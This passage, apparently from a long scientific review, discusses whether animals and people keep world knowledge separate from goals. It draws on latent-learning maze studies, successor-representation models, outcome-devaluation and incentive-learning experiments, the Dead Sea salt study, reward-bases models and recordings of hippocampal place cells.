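Postman describes the most damaging version, which Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran in 1946. They gave thirsty rats 12 days in a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of one arm. The other arm held food for half the rats and nothing for the rest. Then they let the rats drink their fill, made them hungry and tested them. The rats kept going to the water, which habit could explain. But the rats that had found food were also no quicker to learn to choose the food arm than those that had found it empty, so any knowledge they had of the food's location did not help them.

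Spence and Lippitt had earlier obtained the opposite result with rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty during training. Those rats found water at one end of the maze and food at the other, and they chose the correct end when later made hungry or thirsty. The experimenters concluded that rats can learn about a goal they don't need, unless they are pursuing a different one at the time. One would expect this if an animal's current goals determine what it records.

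What an animal finds when it chooses wrongly also makes a large difference. In 1933 Hull trained rats to take one route when hungry and another when thirsty, and both routes ended in the same box. The rats needed 25 training periods of eight days each to reach 80% correct. Leeper put the food and water in separate end boxes, so a rat that chose wrongly found the other reward instead of a closed path. His rats did about as well after a single eight-day period. Leeper took this as support for Tolman, because the rats could learn what led to what on every trial. Hull replied that Leeper's rats were probably both hungry and thirsty after the first few trials, so either route rewarded them. Leeper denied this, citing his records.

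Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the field in 1951 and sorted its experiments into four designs. According to Philip Jensen's summary six years later, the designs that introduced food after unrewarded trials or free exploration gave fairly consistent results. The designs in which the animal met the goal object while it was satiated, or while it wanted something else, gave "highly contradictory" results. These designs come closest to testing whether an animal can swap one goal for another.

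### How the animal explored beforehand

Later experiments varied what the animals did before the reward appeared. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe one by Karn and Munn that compared five groups of rats. One group explored an empty maze on five consecutive days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be. Another group explored for the same amount of time, but the experimenters removed its rats from wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had never explored the maze, and the first group learned fastest.

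Sutherland and Linggard found something similar with rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. Before training, they placed some rats on the platform in its correct position and others on a platform in the wrong position. A third group got its experience in a different pool. The first group easily did best. The rats placed in the wrong position were initially slower than those from the other pool, but overtook them after finding the correct position. Some of what they had learned about the pool was still useful after the goal changed, though some of it initially interfered.

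An SR would produce this pattern because it depends on where the animal used to go. Menezes and colleagues simulated the experiments with an SR agent that used neural networks, giving it 50 unrewarded trials followed by 50 rewarded ones. When the unrewarded trials ended at the future goal, the agent's table came to resemble that of a fully trained agent, particularly for places near the goal. The agent then learned faster than one that had explored without such an endpoint. An agent whose unrewarded trials had ended at a wrong location learned more slowly at first. An agent that learned from a model of the maze did not show these differences.

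The simulation makes the SR a plausible explanation, but two of its features weaken the comparison. First, the SR agent repeatedly replayed staying at the goal, to imitate the time that rats spend confined there, except in the condition where it explored freely. Some of the advantage of ending at the goal may come from that replay. Second, the comparison agent was a poor stand-in for a full planner because it failed to build a usable model of the transitions during exploration. A planner with a good map might show the same differences if it remembered the wrong platform as a place worth reaching. The old goal would then be stored in its reward function and not in its map. Being taken out of the maze may also be rewarding, which would have given Karn and Munn's rats a reason to value the future food site before any food was there.

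### Swapping rewards and swapping routes in people

To tell an SR from a full planner, an experimenter has to change the route as well as the reward. Momennejad and colleagues did this with people in 2017. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which uses the same kind of task, describes the steps. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3. If the first sequence ends in a reward of 10 and the second in a reward of 1, anyone who has learned this prefers to start at A1.

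Participants then relearn part of the task, always starting from the second picture. In *reward revaluation*, the sequences stay the same but the payments swap, so A3 now pays 1 and B3 pays 10. In *transition revaluation*, the last pictures swap but keep their payments, so A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. Finally, participants choose between A1 and B1, which they have not seen since the start. B1 is now the better choice in both conditions, but to work that out they have to combine the new information with the first step they learned earlier.

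An SR can do this only when the payments change places. With γ = 0.9, its row for A1 contains 0.81 for A3 and 0 for B3. After the payments change places, the value of A1 falls to 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 and that of B1 rises to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent switches. If the last pictures change places instead, the agent corrects only its rows for A2 and B2, much as it did at the barrier. It still expects A1 to lead to A3, so it values A1 at 8.1 and makes the wrong choice.

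| What the agent stores | Payments change places | Last pictures change places |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | stays with A1 | stays with A1 |
| SR | switches to B1 | stays with A1 |
| One-step transitions and rewards | switches to B1 | switches to B1 |

Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. An agent that stores only values should do equally badly in both conditions and a perfect planner equally well, so the gap suggests something like a successor representation. The gap is weaker evidence against an imperfect planner. Learning that a familiar picture now leads somewhere else may be harder than learning a new payment, and a planner that remembered the new sequence badly would also do worse when transitions changed.

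A pure SR would have failed completely after the transitions changed, but people did not. They may combine an SR with some step-by-step planning. They may also replay the old first step after learning the new second one, which would update the table in the way Russek and colleagues proposed. The group average could also come from a mixture of people who plan fully and people who don't plan at all. The choice between A1 and B1 doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

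Another result matters more for the question of swapping goals. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues' participants also had difficulty when a change required a new policy, as in the two-room problem. The layout stays the same in such a test, so a planner with a goal-free map should have no special trouble with it. Momennejad and colleagues describe the rigidity they found as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". People can apparently adopt a new goal easily when the paths they already take lead to it, but less easily when they must act differently along the way.

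### Detours on a floor with removable squares

Picture sequences are very different from navigation. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) gave rats and people the same spatial problem and compared both with reinforcement-learning agents. Their "Tartarus maze", described in *Rodent maze studies*, has a floor of 10 × 10 squares that the experimenters can remove to leave gaps. The rats ran on a real floor and the people moved through a virtual one. The goal was hidden, and rearranging the gaps closed old routes and opened new short-cuts.

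De Cothi and colleagues found that rats and people took very similar paths. Of the simulated agents they tested, those with a successor representation (SR) took paths most like those of both species. The people's paths also shared features with those of an agent that searched through possible routes.

Although an SR handles changed routes worst, this result makes sense because the animals and the agents made repeated attempts at each layout and could correct their predictions as they went. Rats and people seem to have adapted gradually, as an SR agent does. A planner that knew every gap from the outset would not have needed to, but rats and people had no way of knowing this, so some of their resemblance to the SR may come from ignorance of the new layout.

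The maze tests flexible use of a map rather than flexible goals, because the animals were looking for the same thing throughout.

### Old solutions to new goals

Someone with a new goal could also recall what worked for earlier goals and pick the solution that best suits the new one, as an agent does in generalised policy improvement.

An example with made-up numbers shows how to distinguish reusing old solutions from full planning. A trader can go through one of three doors. Door 1 leads to 10 loads of timber and door 2 to 10 loads of stone. Door 3 leads to a further choice between 8 loads of timber, 8 loads of stone, and a mixed lot with 7 of each. On some days only timber sells, at a price of 1 per load, and the trader learns to use door 1. On other days only stone sells, at the same price, and the trader learns to use door 2. One day, both sell at 1 per load. A full planner goes through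 door 3 and takes the mixed lot, which is worth 14. A trader who reuses old solutions values door 3 at only 8, because the timber policy would take the timber there and the stone policy would take the stone. That trader therefore goes through door 1 or door 2 and earns 10.

If timber then sells for slightly more than stone, the same trader will favour door 1. Someone acting from habit would ignore the prices and repeat whatever they had done most. Reuse is therefore recognisable, because the person responds sensibly to the new goal but overlooks the best option if no earlier goal called for it.

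Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, looked for this signature in a task with two successive choices, several kinds of feature and changing rewards. They compared people's choices with those of a full planner, a model-free learner, an agent that reuses old policies and one that generalises directly from the values it learned in earlier tasks. Across three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, the policy-reusing agent best explained the choices of participants who learned the task. Restricting the result to these participants is reasonable, since nobody can reuse a solution they never found, but it leaves open what the others were doing.

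*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 38 people in a brain scanner. The participants learned the best solutions to training tasks, then met new tasks with different rewards. They again reused old solutions, choosing among them according to what the new task rewarded. Neither blind repetition nor planning with a complete model of the environment could explain their choices.

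Behaviour alone can't show whether these people lacked a full map or had one and avoided the effort of searching it. Someone who knows a town well may still take the usual road because it is good enough. The scans give some indication of what happened as people chose. During the new tasks, Hall-McMaster and colleagues could detect the old solutions in activity in the visual and prefrontal cortex, and people whose visual areas showed stronger activation of these solutions reused them more. This fits the idea that the brain calls up old solutions as candidates when the goal changes, but it is a correlation, and people might also picture a familiar destination after deciding to go there.

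## Behaviour when the animal's needs change

In most of the experiments so far, experimenters moved a reward or changed a payment. Animals' goals also change when they become hungry, thirsty or ill. A planner that keeps its goal separate from its knowledge of the world should adjust at its next choice. Rats do this in some experiments but not in others.

### Spoiling the food after training

*Outcome devaluation* is the standard test. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food, then makes the food unwanted while the rat is away from the lever. The experimenter can let the rat eat as much of the food as it likes, or inject the rat with lithium chloride after it has eaten the food, which makes it sick and averse to that food. The rat then gets the lever back, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

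The lever delivers no food during this test. If it did, even a model-free animal could learn to press less after tasting the food and finding it revolting. When no food comes, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever leads to this food and that this food is now nasty. Rats gradually stop pressing any unrewarded lever, so the experimenter compares these rats with others whose food is still good.

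The psychologist Christopher Adams found no effect of devaluation in 1980, but a year later he and Anthony Dickinson did. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then paired one kind with illness. In the test, rats made ill after eating the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats made ill after eating the other kind. Both groups had been ill, and both now disliked a food they had eaten in the chamber, so neither sickness nor a dislike of the place can explain the difference.

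In 1982 Adams showed that the effect depends on how long the rats have trained. Devaluing the food made rats press less after 100 rewarded presses, but after 500 they pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. The usual interpretation is that a goal-directed action had become a habit. Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, describe goal-directed actions as regulated by their outcomes, and habits as reflexive responses to whatever comes before them. A habit can therefore keep serving an old goal after the animal stops wanting the outcome.

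Neither result of the test is conclusive, though. A rat that passes may be relying on a successor representation instead of full planning, and a rat that fails may not be acting out of habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) lists stress, neurodegeneration, psychiatric conditions and drugs of abuse alongside overtraining as things that make actions independent of their consequences. Some of these might impair goal-directed control without strengthening any habit.

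### Attempts to produce habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 what looked like Adams's result in humans. Their participants pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practised for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had practised for three days kept pressing.

Others have struggled to reproduce the finding that overtraining creates habits in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts, one of which repeated an earlier published experiment. Eva Pool and colleagues tried again in 2022, with several hundred participants across several laboratories, and found no overall effect of longer training. Some kinds of people may be more prone to such habits than others, but a few days of pressing buttons evidently doesn't produce them reliably.

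Robert Hardwick and colleagues had more success in 2019 by limiting the time people had to respond. Over four days, participants practised pressing a particular key for each of several symbols. The experimenters then changed the correct key for some symbols. When people had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old key, but with slightly more time they pressed the new one. The old response had survived, but people could override it if they had time. This isn't a devaluation test, because the experiment changed the correct response and not the value of the outcome. But it suggests why the ordinary test might miss habits in people, who usually have plenty of time to notice that they no longer want the snack.

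### Thirsty rats and sugar water

A devaluation test makes an outcome worse. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Gerard Dawson asked whether rats would also recognise that an outcome had become more useful. They trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action producing sugar water and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with no rewards available.

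In Dickinson and Dawson's experiments, thirsty rats that had learned which action produced sugar water favoured that action only if they had already consumed the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the kind of reward they had trained with made no difference. Drinking sugar water while thirsty was enough, but drinking plain water was not. The experience worked whether it came before or after the rats had learned about the lever and chain.

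Dickinson and Dawson called this *incentive learning*, which means learning what an outcome is worth in a given state of need by consuming it in that state. Bernard Balleine found the same for different levels of hunger. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson then tested thirst in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (1992). They let 32 rats taste a flavoured drink on three days, half while thirsty and half just after free access to water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the test, half of each group drank their fill of water.

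The table gives the number of presses in the unrewarded test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

| When the rats first tasted the drink | Tested thirsty | Tested after drinking their fill |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

When tested with a lever that produced no drink, rats that had only ever had the drink while thirsty did not press less if they were no longer thirsty. If anything they pressed more, though with eight rats in each group this difference could easily have been chance. The only group that pressed reliably less than the others was the one that had previously tasted the drink while not thirsty and was again not thirsty in the test. When the lever produced the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones. The drink was therefore worth less to rats that weren't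 thirsty, but the inexperienced ones had not allowed for this when they pressed the lever without tasting the drink.

The rats might have associated the whole chamber with a more or less attractive drink. To check, Lopez and colleagues trained other rats to work for two drinks in the same chamber, one with a lever and the other with a chain. Each rat had previously tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the 24 rats that learned both actions were tested while not thirsty, they worked less for the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. The chamber was the same for both actions, so the rats must have used what they knew about which action produced which drink.

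This is fairly good evidence that brains keep knowledge and goals apart. The rats learned what the drink was worth before they had ever worked for it, and later applied that to an action they had learned in a different motivational state. But the rats also had to learn the reward function. A thirsty rat may know that a lever produces sugar water without having sugar water as a goal.

The same thing happened with heat. R. W. Hendersen and J. Graham trained rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp. When they cooled the room, the rats kept avoiding the lamp, even though the warmth would now have been useful. The rats avoided it less only if they had previously experienced it in the cold. Similarly, Balleine and Dickinson found that rats worked less for a food that had made them ill only if they had encountered it again before the test.

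There are exceptions. Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain for different foods, then paired one food with illness once. The rats immediately worked less for that food, although they hadn't tasted it again. In another of Dickinson and Dawson's experiments, rats trained while thirsty and tested while hungry pressed more for sugar water than for salt water without any special experience. Thirsty rats eat less dry food, so these rats may have been hungry when they first drank the sugar water, which would make this less of an exception than it looks. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that less hungry rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state, but the size of this effect depended on the amount of lever training.

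### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In one well-known experiment, rats adjusted to a need they had apparently never had before. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a metal lever as a warning signal. The lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube in the rat's mouth delivered a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The rats did not have to press anything. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing.

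The 12 rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its solution, the experimenters injected them with two drugs that mimic the signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day, they presented the levers without any solutions. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them.

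The change was specific to the salt lever. The rats were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third one. Later that day they received the salt solution again, and their facial reactions mostly showed pleasure. After several days with free access to salt, their deficiency was gone and the salt lever partly regained its repulsiveness, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

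A model-free agent that had learned only a value for the salt lever would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the solution and found the taste pleasant. The rats must have remembered something about the taste itself, which their brains could re-evaluate given their new need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that learned cues interact with an animal's internal state.

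Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. The formula adds the natural logarithm of κ, a number representing the animal's current state, to a cue's learned value. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stays the same. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and the injection raises κ to 20, whose logarithm is about 3, the new value is about 1 and the rat approaches.

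This explanation is incomplete. If κ had risen for every cue, the sugar lever should have become more attractive, and the third lever should have gone from 0 to 3. So κ has to rise only for cues that predict salt, but a learned value of −2 doesn't indicate whether the lever predicts salt or an electric shock. Robinson and Berridge recognise that the rats needed a memory of saltiness, but the formula leaves out how the brain matches that memory to the need.

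Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes it as the only food known to change from a punishment to a reward depending on what the body needs. A severe shortage can kill, so evolution may have given rats a response to salt that they don't have for other foods. But such a response can't be the whole explanation, because Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments in which salt-deprived rats didn't work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived.

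### Signals and actions

Dickinson and Balleine explain the conflicting results by distinguishing two kinds of learning. In *Pavlovian* learning, the animal learns that a signal predicts an outcome, as when a lever appears before salt reaches the mouth. In *instrumental* learning, it learns that its own action produces an outcome. *Motivational control of goal directed action* proposes that current needs directly change the effect of Pavlovian signals, even if the animal has never had the outcome in that state of need. Instrumental actions depend on the value the animal has learned from experience to assign to the outcome.

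In Balleine's 1992 experiments on hunger, rats pressed a lever and then had to push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained while hungry, and had never eaten the pellets when full, kept pressing the lever when tested full but seldom opened the flap. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when tested hungry but opened the flap often. In the same rats, the change in hunger immediately affected flap opening but had little effect on lever pressing, which came a few seconds earlier in the sequence.

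Opening a flap is as much an action as pressing a lever, but under the two-process account it has to count as approaching a place that signals food. That is reasonable, because the food tray probably offered the sight and smell of food. But it means an experimenter can't tell which process is at work just from the fact that the animal had to act.

An experiment that Dickinson and D. J. Nicholas published in 1983 illustrates the problem. In outline, some rats pressed a lever for salt water and received plain water for free, while others pressed for plain water and received salt water for free. The experimenters then deprived all the rats of salt and tested them without rewards. Both groups pressed more than they would have without the deficiency, and they pressed equally often. Salt deprivation had made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, so they pressed the lever whether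 or not it had ever produced any. Without the second group, the extra pressing would have looked like evidence for flexible planning, with a new goal guiding an old action.

### Byrnes's narrow channel

Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, doubts that the distinction between signals and actions matters much to the rat. Byrnes studies motivation in the brain to learn how people could control the motives of future brain-like AI. In his account, the animal uses a large learned model of the world to think about its situation and possible actions. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the rules about needs, such as "salt is good when the body lacks it". The only information those circuits get from the world model is a limited set of predictions, which learned circuits derive from whatever the animal is thinking about.

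One of these predictions is a general estimate of how good the current thought or plan is, which Byrnes calls *valence*. The others concern particular bodily events, such as salt reaching the tongue, and he calls them *visceral* predictions. A change in need can therefore affect behaviour in two ways:

- The animal may have learned from experience that a thought of sugar water is good when it comes with a feeling of thirst. The general estimate then rises as soon as the thirsty animal thinks of getting some.
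- The visceral prediction may stay the same while the innate circuits respond to it differently. When the lever appeared, the rats in the salt experiment expected salt just as they had before. Their innate circuits now treated this expectation as good.

Dickinson and Dawson's inexperienced rats could use neither route. They had never drunk sugar water while thirsty, so the general estimate could not reflect its value in that state. Byrnes thinks the visceral prediction didn't reach the innate circuits because the rat still had to press the lever, walk to the tray and open the flap before it could drink. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt solution arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. He proposes that visceral predictions fade quickly with delay, distraction or intervening steps, whereas the general estimate can spread back to much earlier actions.

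This accounts for Balleine's flap, which was one step from the food, while the lever was several steps away. Balleine and colleagues later found a similar pattern with two actions in a fixed order. They trained rats to perform both for sugar, then made the rats ill. Letting the rats taste the sugar again reduced the first action in the test but had no effect on the second, which came just before the reward. Both actions were instrumental by the ordinary definition, but they differed in how close they were to the sugar. Dickinson and Balleine's theory can accommodate this too, by giving Pavlovian signals more influence near the reward.

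Byrnes also retells a story about Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off for more watermelon. He first felt nauseous when he saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. The thought of watermelon had still attracted him when he set off, and his new aversion took effect only when he was close to it.

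A direct test would vary only the delay between the lever's appearance and the salt solution. If Byrnes is right, salt-deprived rats should be less attracted to a lever that appears a minute before the solution, even though the lever is still a purely Pavlovian signal. The existing experiments don't settle this, since they differ in several ways at once. Byrnes allows that predictions of salt might spread further than predictions of relief from thirst. He also suggests that the rats might have generalised from earlier life, if they had occasionally been slightly short of salt and eaten slightly salty food, which would make the salt experiment another case of learning from experience.

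Generalisation does seem to explain one discrepancy. Shipley and Colwill found in 1996 that thirsty rats favoured the action that earned sugar water, even if they had never drunk it while thirsty. Their sugar water was more dilute than Dickinson and Balleine's, who got the same result when they diluted theirs. Weak sugar water may taste enough like plain water for a rat to treat it as something it has often drunk when thirsty. In January 2026 Byrnes added that his explanation of the watermelon story was too simple. After gagging, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy at the thought of watermelon, so at least some visceral predictions in people must extend further than Byrnes had suggested.

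The account is attractive because it explains how a rat can have all the information it needs and still fail to act on it. The rat's world model contains the route to the sugar water, and its innate circuits reward drinking when it is thirsty, but it doesn't plan to drink because the relevant prediction never passes from the world model to those circuits. Such a system keeps knowledge and goals separate, yet a change in need may not affect a plan several steps long until the animal has learned what that need makes worthwhile.

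### Reward bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler way for a need to change behaviour at once, which requires neither a map nor planning. The animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food, water and salt, and weights these values by its current needs. If *Vᵢ*(*x*) is the discounted amount of reward type *i* that the animal expects from state *x* onwards, and *mᵢ* is how much it currently needs that type, the total value is:

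*V*(*x*) = Σ *mᵢVᵢ*(*x*)

Each *Vᵢ* comes from the ordinary model-free learning rule, applied to one type of reward at a time:

*Vᵢ*(*x*) ← *Vᵢ*(*x*) + α × [*rᵢ*(*x*) + γ*Vᵢ*(*x′*) − *Vᵢ*(*x*)]

Here *rᵢ*(*x*) is the amount of that reward in the current state, and *x′* is the next state.

Suppose an animal stands at a fork. The left path leads in two steps to a pool with 10 units of water, and the right path leads in two steps to a bush with 6 units of food. With γ = 0.9 as before, an animal that has explored both paths stores the values in the first two rows. Its weights are 1 for food and 0.1 for water when it is hungry, and the reverse when it is thirsty.

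| | Left path | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| Stored water value | 8.1 | 0 |
| Stored food value | 0 | 4.86 |
| Total when hungry | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| Total when thirsty | 8.1 | 0.49 |

The animal goes right when hungry and left when thirsty, and it can switch without tasting anything or learning anything new. An agent that had stored only the total reward it expected from each direction while hungry would keep going right when thirsty.

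The model explains the salt experiment in the same way. Millidge and colleagues suggest that a weight could depend on how far the body is from its ideal level, so that the weight for salt is negative when the body has too much and positive when it has too little. If a lever predicts 10 units of salt one step ahead, its stored salt value is 9, so the lever is worth −9 when the weight is −1 and 9 when the weight is +1. Unlike in the formula with κ, the animal stores an amount of salt and not just an overall level of unpleasantness.

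Recordings of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, provide some preliminary evidence. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 such neurons in one monkey that was expecting either juice or banana. The type of reward affected how strongly seven of them responded to its value. Most of the neurons reflected a mixture of both types, so the brain doesn't seem to have a separate set of dopamine neurons for each reward. However, simulations showed that a network could learn the separate values from mixed signals.

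The model explains incentive learning less well. Lopez and colleagues' rats learned to press a lever for a drink while thirsty, so under the model they should have stored a high water value for the lever. Once they were no longer thirsty, the weight for water should have fallen and they should have pressed less, whatever their earlier experience, but the inexperienced rats did not. Millidge and colleagues also propose a version in which animals learn more slowly about rewards they don't currently need. This could explain why Dickinson and Dawson's hungry rats learned little about the lever's value for thirst, but not why drinking sugar water beforehand, with no lever present, was enough to overcome this. Perhaps the model describes how needs affect signals close to the reward, and some other process governs actions further from it.

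Like a successor representation, the stored values also depend on how the animal behaved while learning them. In the earlier two-room example, with water at A and food at B and C, a thirsty animal that always turned to A would store a food value of 0 for room L. When it got hungry, it would enter room R for the smaller meal.

Millidge and colleagues describe their model as a compressed successor representation. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three types of object, it performed about as well as the full successor representation when the valuable object changed, while storing 108 numbers instead of 1,296. It stores less because it discards information about everything except the three chosen rewards.

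Suppose the animal at the fork develops a need for clay, and there is clay beside the bush. An animal with a successor representation can assign the clay a worth of 10 and immediately value the right path at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, because it has stored how often it expects to visit that spot. An animal with only water and food values has to learn a new value from scratch, because no combination of the two weights picks out clay. It also has to relearn if the water moves from the pool to the bush, since its stored water value still leads it to the left.

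Changing the weights therefore lets the animal switch only among goals that someone or evolution chose before it started learning. Millidge and colleagues think such goals cover most of what an animal needs, because its wants vary mainly along familiar dimensions such as hunger and tiredness. They suggest that brains may also learn new reward types, but leave open whether dopamine neurons can come to represent them.

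## Recordings of the hippocampal map when the goal moves

Researchers can record an animal's place cells, change the goal, and check whether the firing changes with it. This is a more direct way to study how the brain stores what the animal knows, which behaviour alone can't show.

How place cells should respond when the food moves depends on what they encode. If the hippocampus holds a plain map, little should change except the firing that marks the food's location. If it holds a successor representation (SR), firing should change more widely, but only as fast as the animal's habits change.

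### Place cells as predictions

*The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) argues for the SR. In this theory, each place cell stands for one place, and its firing rate reflects how many visits to that place the animal can expect from its current location. The activity of all the cells at one moment is a row of the table *M*, and a single cell's firing across the whole environment, called its place field, is a column.

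For an animal that wanders at random in an open room, the column looks like an ordinary place field, with a peak in the middle and weaker firing all around. The theory predicts a different shape when the animal has regular habits. Suppose a rat always runs from left to right along a track, one square per step, and γ = 0.9. The cell for square 10 then has a value of 1 on square 10, 0.9 on square 9 and 0.81 on square 8, but 0 on square 11, because the rat has already passed square 10. The field therefore stretches opposite to the direction of travel. Experimenters had found this skew in rats that ran repeatedly in one direction. A cell that responded only to distance could not produce it, since squares 9 and 11 are equally far from square 10.

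Stachenfeld and colleagues explain several other findings in the same way. Place fields tend to stop at a barrier because an animal on one side won't reach the other side soon. When experimenters block a path in a maze, fields near the barrier change more than distant ones, because the discount gives less weight to steps further in the future. The theory also applies to more than places. When people watched sequences of abstract pictures, their hippocampal activity was similar for pictures that tended to have the same successors.

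Hollup and colleagues had rats swim around a ring-shaped pool until they found a hidden platform. The segment containing the platform had the most place field centres, and the segment just before it had the second most. A successor representation (SR) predicts extra firing in both segments, because the rats lingered at the platform and usually approached it from the same side. It also predicts larger fields near the platform, but Hollup and colleagues found that they were about the same size as elsewhere. For this reason, Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that their account of reward is incomplete.

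In this theory, a reward affects the map only by changing what the animal does. Introducing food should therefore have no immediate effect on place fields, which should shift gradually as the animal changes its habits and experiences the results.

Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, object that existing models of this kind start from a fixed, even spread of place fields, whereas real fields gather around rewards and objects. Their model reproduces this gathering by feeding the hippocampus a reward signal from the lateral entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward* reports such a signal in mice that ran along a virtual track for water. Many cells were active near the reward, one group before it and another after it. If these cells cause the gathering,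 goals enter the map directly, without the animal's habits having to change first.

### Longer predictions in the subiculum

The best recent evidence for the SR comes from the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus, which receives much of its input from CA1. Subicular cells respond to walls, corners and directions of travel, and nobody had a single explanation for all these responses. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 ordinary place cells and trained an SR on their activity, using the paths that real rats and mice had taken through square boxes.

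Rodents tend to run along walls and pause in corners. An SR trained on their paths therefore produced long fields beside the walls and fields that covered several corners, much like those in the subiculum. About 36% of the simulated cells met the criterion for wall-responsive cells, compared with 41% of the real ones. To compare whole populations, Bennett and colleagues divided each box into nine parts and measured how similar the firing was between parts. The pattern in the real cells correlated at 0.89 with the SR trained on real paths, 0.85 with one trained on random walks, and 0.79 with the simulated place cells alone.

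The subiculum also seems to predict further ahead than CA1. The best-fitting γ was about 0.995 for subicular cells and 0.9 for CA1 cells. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count, and the simulation took about ten steps per second, these values correspond to about 20 seconds and 1 second.

For CA1, however, the SR trained on real paths did not fit significantly better than either alternative. This is awkward for the original theory, because researchers have recorded many of the best-known place cells in CA1. The test may have been too weak to detect a difference, because it used only eight rats and because a prediction that reaches one second ahead looks a lot like a plain place field. For now, though, the evidence for a predictive map is better one step downstream of CA1 than in CA1.

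Bennett and colleagues studied habits that had little to do with goals, but the same mechanism would record the effects of a goal that an animal had pursued for a long time. CA1 could then hold a fairly neutral map while regions downstream of the subiculum received one shaped by old goals.

### When a goal changes in worth

The clearest evidence that place cells do not respond to a goal's value comes from Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019), in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*. They trained six rats in a round arena 76 cm across, with two unmarked goal zones. When a rat entered one of the zones and waited there for two seconds, an overhead dispenser dropped a food pellet. The pellet rolled to an unpredictable spot, where the rat had to find it, so the rat earned the food in one place and ate it in another.

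Both zones gave one pellet in some sessions, while in others one of them gave three pellets or none. No cue signalled the change, but the rats soon came to prefer the better zone. Duvelle and colleagues recorded 104 place cells in CA1 and in CA3, the region that feeds into it. When they compared each cell's firing map in the first session with its later maps, the average correlation was 0.69, whether or not the value of a goal had changed. Place fields did not gather at the better goal, and cells with a field at a goal fired equally strongly regardless of the goal's value.

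Individual place cells did sometimes change their firing at a goal. When the goal began to yield three pellets, 25% of cells fired significantly more or less there at least once, and 17.5% did so when it stopped yielding any. Researchers had found similar percentages in earlier experiments and taken them as evidence that the hippocampus encodes value. But Duvelle and colleagues recorded 29 of the cells repeatedly under the same conditions, and none responded consistently to value. Some of the one-off changes must have been chance, because a cell tested in four independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

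The cells did respond to the goals in another way. While a rat waited in a goal zone, even cells whose place fields lay elsewhere fired more than in similar zones that were not goals, at a median of 0.22 or 0.33 spikes per second, depending on the zone, compared with 0.10 to 0.12. This extra firing was the same for good and bad goals. The hippocampus apparently registered that the rat was at a goal, and some other part of the brain must have tracked how good the goal was.

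These results count against a map that includes value, but they can't distinguish a plain map from an SR. The goals never moved. The rats also kept visiting both zones and searched the whole arena for the pellet after each successful wait, so their paths changed too little for an SR to predict much of a shift.

### Cells that follow the reward

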